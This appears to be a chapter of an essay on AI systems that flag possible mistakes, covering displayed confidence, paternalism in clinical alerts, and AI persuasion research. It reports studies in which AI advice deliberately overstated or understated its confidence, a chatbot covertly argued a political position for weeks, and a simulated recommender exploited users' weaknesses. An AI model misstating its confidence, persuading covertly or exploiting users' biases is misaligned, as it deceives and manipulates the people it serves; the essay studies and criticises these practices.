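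### Which confidence to show

A system needs calibrated probabilities to decide when to flag, but these are not always the most useful numbers to show the person.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people questions such as which of two cities a photograph showed. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a scale, saw advice on the same scale, and could then revise their answer, which they did only about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to find the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers. This confidence made the advice look more certain than it was.

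Exaggeration generally improved people's final accuracy. In a follow-up with British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on questions about paintings and 1.7 on questions about cities. This is probably because the advice was more accurate than the people. On paintings, the advice was right about 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. Exaggeration raises w as well as h, and it could do harm if the advice were less accurate.

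Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. They assumed that people's reactions would stay the same, but a doctor who noticed that "95% sure" was often wrong would probably discount it. An assistant that exaggerated its confidence on purpose would also break OpenAI's rule against misleading people.

Understating confidence can also help if the aim is to improve people's own judgement. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 novices who judged the probability that images showed cancerous white blood cells. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then worked without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's answers.

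Only people who saw the cautious display became better calibrated. Their calibration error, where 0 is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' error barely changed. A well-calibrated model that is nearly always right has to state near-certainty most of the time, which is a poor example for novices who are already too sure of themselves. All three groups became 3 to 4 points more accurate, with no clear difference between them, so people who saw the cautious display may mainly have learned to be less certain about everything.

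A system can make its confidence more useful, and keep it honest, by taking account of what the person already thinks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that perfectly calibrated confidence can prevent a sensible person from making the best decisions. A sensible person here is someone who never becomes less inclined to act when the AI's confidence or their own goes up.

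Suppose an AI gives a doctor one of two estimates of a child's chance of pneumonia, 40% or 60%, and the doctor is either worried or not. All four combinations are equally common. The invented figures below are the true chances of pneumonia for each combination.

| | AI shows 40% | AI shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is not worried | 10% | 80% |
| Doctor is worried | 70% | 40% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because the average chance of pneumonia in each column equals the probability the AI shows. But a worried doctor should treat the child when the AI shows 40% and not when it shows 60%. This could happen if a worried doctor who disagrees with the AI has usually noticed something it can't detect, while a loud cough has often misled both of them when they agree. Treating whenever pneumonia is more likely than not gives the right decision 75% of the time, which is the best possible rate.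 A doctor who always treats more readily when the AI shows a higher probability can be right at most 70% of the time.

The remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is called multicalibration. The system would first ask for the doctor's view, then show a worried doctor 70% or 40% and an unworried one 10% or 80%. Each number would be accurate for that doctor's situation, and the doctor would make the best decision by following the higher ones.

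The same researchers tested the idea with 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025). Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence and could change their guess. The researchers biased which cards players saw to vary how well the AI's confidence fitted the players' own. Among players whose first guess was wrong, those in the two groups with a better fit were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess.

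Those groups also saw different evidence, which could explain part of the gain. A fairer test used the same biased cards as the group with the worst fit and adjusted only the AI's numbers, through multicalibration. This improved the players' final guesses by about 2 percentage points, a small gain that did not require showing them misleading numbers.

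## When flagging becomes paternalism

Even an accurate flag can be disrespectful. People may accept that a system knows more than they do about drugs or software and still object when it keeps questioning a choice they have thought about. Philosophers discuss this as paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for their own good and without their consent.

### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may seize them and turn them back. Mill thinks this does not really infringe their liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants and they do not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn them and let them cross, since only they can judge whether their reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children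 and for people too delirious, excited or absorbed to think clearly.

Mill's justification for using force rarely applies to clinical software. The software usually can't establish with certainty that an order is a mistake, and it can nearly always show a message before the patient receives the drug. If there is time to warn the doctor, Mill's argument provides little support for changing the order instead.

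The clinic differs from the bridge because a doctor's prescription affects a child, while the person on the bridge risks their own life. Mill allows society to restrain conduct that harms others, so a hospital that blocks a dangerous order to protect a patient may be heavy-handed, but it isn't being paternalistic towards the doctor. The charge of paternalism fits better when an adult asks an AI assistant about taking leftover amoxicillin for their own cold. It can also fit the doctor's case if the flag is meant to help the doctor make choices they will be happier with.

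### Whether a flag interferes with a choice

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, suggests that someone acts paternalistically towards another person when all of these conditions hold:

- What they do, or fail to do, interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy.
- They do it without the person's consent.
- They do it only because they believe it will make the person better off or promote the person's interests or values.

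Doctors often haven't consented to flags, because a clinic's managers can install the software without asking them. But an ordinary flag does not interfere with anyone's liberty. Dworkin says the same of the warning on a packet of cigarettes, which smokers can read and ignore. Software that secretly replaced the leftover amoxicillin with a harmless pill would interfere with the person's liberty, and would be paternalistic if it did so only for that person's benefit.

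*Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) describes Joel Feinberg's distinction between two forms of paternalism. Hard paternalism interferes with choices that mainly affect the person making them, even when those choices are voluntary. Soft paternalism interferes only when they are substantially involuntary, for example because the person does not know an important fact. According to a passage quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*, Feinberg also allowed the state to step in temporarily to find out whether a choice is voluntary.

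Dworkin illustrates the difference with Mill's bridge. If the traveller speaks only Japanese and cannot understand the warning, a soft paternalist would hold them back to find out whether they knew about the damage. If they knew and still wanted to cross, the soft paternalist would let them go, but a hard paternalist might still stop them.

A pop-up that holds an order until the doctor clicks "continue" resembles this brief stop. It can catch a menu slip and give a misinformed doctor the missing fact. Once the doctor has read the message and confirmed the order, the need to check whether the doctor knows that fact can't justify a second stop. The comparison is loose because, as *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (Arneson, 2005) explains, Feinberg was writing about criminal law. A click is a far smaller imposition than a criminal penalty, so a pop-up needs less justification.

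### Means and ends

Some people who accept paternalism would interfere only with the means a person chooses, while others would also interfere with the person's ends. Dworkin gives the example of someone about to jump out of a window. If they believe they will float gently to the ground, they are mistaken about a fact, and stopping them serves their own ends. But if they are jumping because they value spontaneity, stopping them overrules that value.

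The same distinction applies to advice. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares good advice to a satellite navigation device, which picks the route but leaves the destination to the driver. Suppose a doctor orders amoxicillin for a child with a wet cough because they wrongly believe wet coughs are bacterial. The doctor wants to treat the child effectively and the drug won't do that, so a message correcting the belief concerns the doctor's means, not the goal.

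If the doctor knows the cough is viral and wants to reassure the mother, the message adds nothing. A pop-up headed "Prescribing error" would be worse, because it presents a disagreement about priorities as a factual mistake. The software could still suggest that the doctor explain which symptoms to watch for and when to return, which might reassure the mother without a drug.

Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, asks whether a person is mistaken by their own standards or only by someone else's. A doctor who has resolved to prescribe fewer antibiotics, but gives in when a parent is worried, is mistaken by their own standards. If the doctor has instead thought about it and decided that reassuring the parent matters more, the prescription is a mistake only by someone else's standards.

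A clinic may still require doctors to follow the outside standard, because needless antibiotics can harm the child and increase resistance. It should then present the rule openly as clinic policy, so that doctors can argue with whoever wrote it. That is harder to do when the software just flags their values as errors.

### How a flag can still be paternalistic

Some philosophers think that even giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that this can happen when the adviser distrusts the person's ability to decide, conveys that distrust and intrudes on a decision that belongs to the person. The managers who configure flagging software might distrust the people it flags, even though the software itself doesn't. A doctor who has to defend every antibiotic order while colleagues do not will conclude that the managers distrust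 her judgment.

Flags often become intrusive through repetition. If a doctor has already explained that a child's family lives a day's journey away, the doctor doesn't need to see the same flag when renewing the child's prescription. Repeating it would influence the doctor mainly by wearing them down.

Making a choice harder can also restrict it, even if it remains available. Mill opposed taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to get, arguing that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for people who cannot afford the higher price. Requiring doctors to justify overriding a flag in writing can have a similar effect. A justification that takes 30 seconds uses a sixth of a three-minute consultation, so a doctor with a full waiting room may drop the order to avoid the form, without being persuaded that the order was wrong.

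This complicates the finding that warning systems work better when clinicians must give a reason for ignoring the advice. Some of that gain may come from clinicians who reconsider, and some from those who follow the advice to avoid paperwork. The patient may benefit either way, but only the clinicians who reconsider are exercising their own judgement.

Mill did accept some inconvenience where a choice could endanger other people. He suggested that sellers of poison ask what the buyer wanted it for and record the answer, which would hardly burden honest buyers. He objected to requiring a medical certificate for every sale because getting one would always be expensive and sometimes impossible. By the same reasoning, a clinic has a good case for asking why a doctor wants a drug that could seriously harm the patient, and a weaker case for requiring a long written explanation every time a doctor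 treats a cough.

Whether the person asked for the advice also matters. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* lists tests that Rizzo and Whitman use to separate harmless advice from more troubling kinds, including whether the person invited it and whether they imposed it on themselves. A doctor who gets a pop-up while typing a prescription usually hasn't invited advice, unlike an adult who asks an assistant whether to take leftover amoxicillin.

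### Whether people have a hidden preference to serve

A common defence of flags is that they help people do what they would choose if they were thinking clearly. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein make a similar case for "nudges", which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. They want nudges to make people better off, as judged by the people themselves.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that such a judgement may not exist. They think the defence assumes a perfectly rational self inside each person, with stable preferences that ordinary human psychology distorts. This objection goes deeper than the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour because, if they are right, there may not always be a settled preference to infer.

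In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received a mug and said what they would sell it for. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The gap seems irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which price is the mistake.

Infante and colleagues use an imaginary cafeteria customer, Joe, to show that better reasoning may not help. Joe picks cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, but has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not determine which is better overall, and SuperReasoner feels the same pull as Joe towards whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues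 see no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following it. If they are right, correcting all of Joe's errors would not reveal a hidden preference for fruit.

They accept that some cases are clear. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who pays more than necessary has made a mistake. Prescribing a wrong dose or a drug the patient is allergic to is also clearly a mistake, since hardly any doctor wants to do either. Weighing a small risk of missing pneumonia against the harm of a needless antibiotic is less clear, like the choice between the cake and the fruit.

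Sunstein replies that many people do have clear aims before anyone nudges them. One of his examples is Luke, who has heart disease, wants to take his medicines and appreciates text reminders. Others have a problem with self-control and welcome help. In a quick online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had such a problem.

Sunstein concedes that his standard does not settle every case. In one example, Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it, and is equally content either way. Sunstein suggests looking directly at which choice would improve Thomas's welfare, or at what well-informed people usually choose.

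Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, agrees about Luke but doubts that Thomas's contentment proves anything. Just before the operation, Thomas might read a website that presents the risks the other way and wish he had refused. His judgement depends on how someone framed the decision, so it isn't evidence of which framing was right. Sugden also points out that the survey question was itself a nudge, because it began by saying that many people believe they have such a problem.

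In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2023) uses a structural notion of rationality to defend the idea of correcting people's preferences without assuming an inner rational self. On such a view, a doctor who wants to prescribe fewer needless antibiotics but keeps prescribing them to avoid awkward conversations has aims and choices that conflict. A flag can point out the conflict, but it can't establish whether the doctor should give up the aim or the choices.

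The critique therefore counts more heavily against systems that correct choices than against those that flag them. A correcting system has to act on an estimate of what the person wants, while a flag can supply a fact and let the person decide. But the designer still has to word the flag, and the wording can influence the decision. In Dworkin's example, more people accept an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Showing both figures is an easy way to avoid steering the choice.

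### What persuasion experiments show about flags

The worry about wording is greater if AI systems are unusually persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the conversations, an AI or a human tried to change someone's view on a British policy question. On a 100-point scale of agreement, elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers increased it by about 7.

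The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

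These systems had instructions to persuade, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A flag is usually a sentence or two shown to someone who knows the subject, so the experiments don't show that doctors would give in to one. They are still a reason to keep flags short, because a doctor can check one fact about a child's breathing rate, but a screen full of claims may persuade the doctor just because there are so many. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less for a prescription, because the doctor signs it within minutes.

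Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some people's views of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for a specific basic income proposal by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, although a broader measure of opinion showed a tiny effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points, measured immediately afterwards.

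These results don't show that brief or hidden influence is harmless. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument because the subject didn't come up. In a separate test, the researchers told the chatbot to present social media favourably and paid people to discuss it. That moved opinion about five times as much as the covert basic income arguments did, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. In a clinic, every order for amoxicillin raises the subject and gives the software a chance to influence the decision.

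The large effect of the open conversation also shows that persuasion can remain strong when the persuader is honest about it. Openness instead helps people by letting them discount the advice, ask who wrote it or leave. Under a useful test that Dworkin discusses, influence limits a person's autonomy if they would reject it once they became aware of it. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. OpenAI's rule against steering users towards a goal of the model's own would forbid this kind of hidden agenda.

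### Exploiting the biases a system has learned

A system that can recognise someone's bias has also learned how to take advantage of it. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one video a day from 1,000 choices. Some features of a video match what the user enjoys, while others, such as cliffhangers, exploit the user's weaknesses. The chance that the user watches to the end is

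P(watch) = exp(−a − b)

where a measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and b how far it is from their weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 − 100a to the user, and doing something else is worth 0.

Suppose one video has a = 0.05 and b = 0.7, and another has a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. The user would finish the first video 47% of the time and gain 5 from it, but would finish the second video 74% of the time and lose 10. A service designed to maximize the number of videos people finish would recommend the second.

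In the simulation, a service that knew everything about its users and aimed for completed videos succeeded about 77% of the time but left users with an average reward of −2.4. A service that chose the videos users would like best succeeded 46% of the time and gave them an average reward of about +3. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values.

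The result follows partly from the researchers' assumption that weaknesses bring users no benefit. The simulation also shows that the service's goal matters as much as its knowledge. If software has learned that a doctor gives in to urgent wording, it could use such wording to stop a dangerous order or to raise its own acceptance rate. A developer paid by a drug company would have a worse motive. Mill thought the freedom to give advice was harder to defend when the adviser profits from it, and a clinic buying such software should ask what the seller gains when doctors comply.

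### When silence fails the person

Saying nothing can also be disrespectful. Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers omissions, and he considers it a clear case of interference to withhold information that someone has a right to. Mill thought sellers should label poisons because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous.

Breakey (2023) describes Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna avoids mentioning some facts about fetal development because she expects they would lead Bob to what she considers the wrong conclusion. She has decided for Bob which facts he can be trusted with, even though she hasn't pressured him. An assistant would be doing the same if it hid a drug's side effects to avoid putting someone off a useful treatment.

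Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats offering people reasons on moral questions as an essential way to recognise them as rational. On this view, an assistant that polishes a user's angry email without mentioning the likely consequences treats the user as someone to please rather than someone who can weigh a reason and reject it, so its silence isn't neutral.

A system cannot mention every doubt, and leaving out a warning that is probably wrong or trivial is good judgement. Silence is harder to defend when the system has strong evidence of a serious mistake and the developer suppresses the warning because users dislike criticism. In the clinic, suppressing the warning also fails the child, who had no say in how the software was set up.

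### Keeping a flag respectful

An AI that flags a possible mistake should at least give its reason, so that the person can judge the advice instead of obeying it. If it tells a doctor "No breathing rate recorded," the doctor can check whether that is true. But reasons can also make bad advice more convincing. In the study of skin diagnoses, physicians who were right switched to the AI's wrong answer far more often when a source seemed to support it. A short reason that the person can verify immediately reduces this risk, but some important reasons are long and difficult to verify.

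An easy override leaves the decision with the person, but people may dismiss a one-click flag without reading it, and someone else may be harmed. Dismissing a flag should therefore take more effort when the potential harm to others is greater. An adult should be able to dismiss a warning about their own cold immediately, while a doctor ordering a possibly fatal combination of drugs for a child can reasonably be asked to confirm the order. The system should then store the answer and repeat the warning only if something relevant changes, such as the child's breathing, although this means that an answer given in a hurry will also suppress later warnings.

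Letting people switch flags off addresses the problem of consent. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai, holds that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will, and someone who can stop the advice at any time has less to complain about. But the doctor who is sure that wet coughs are bacterial is the one most likely to find the warnings useless and turn them off. Individuals should control warnings about their own affairs, but a clinic has good reason to keep on some warnings that protect patients.

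People could instead sign up for warnings in advance. Sugden mentions a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users that let gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts for a time. Users locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900, so an option like this may reach few of the people it could help. A clinic might do better by asking all its doctors, on a quiet afternoon, which warnings they want on a busy morning. Infante and colleagues' critique still applies, because a doctor's view on the quiet afternoon isn't necessarily truer than the one they hold with a frightened parent in the room.
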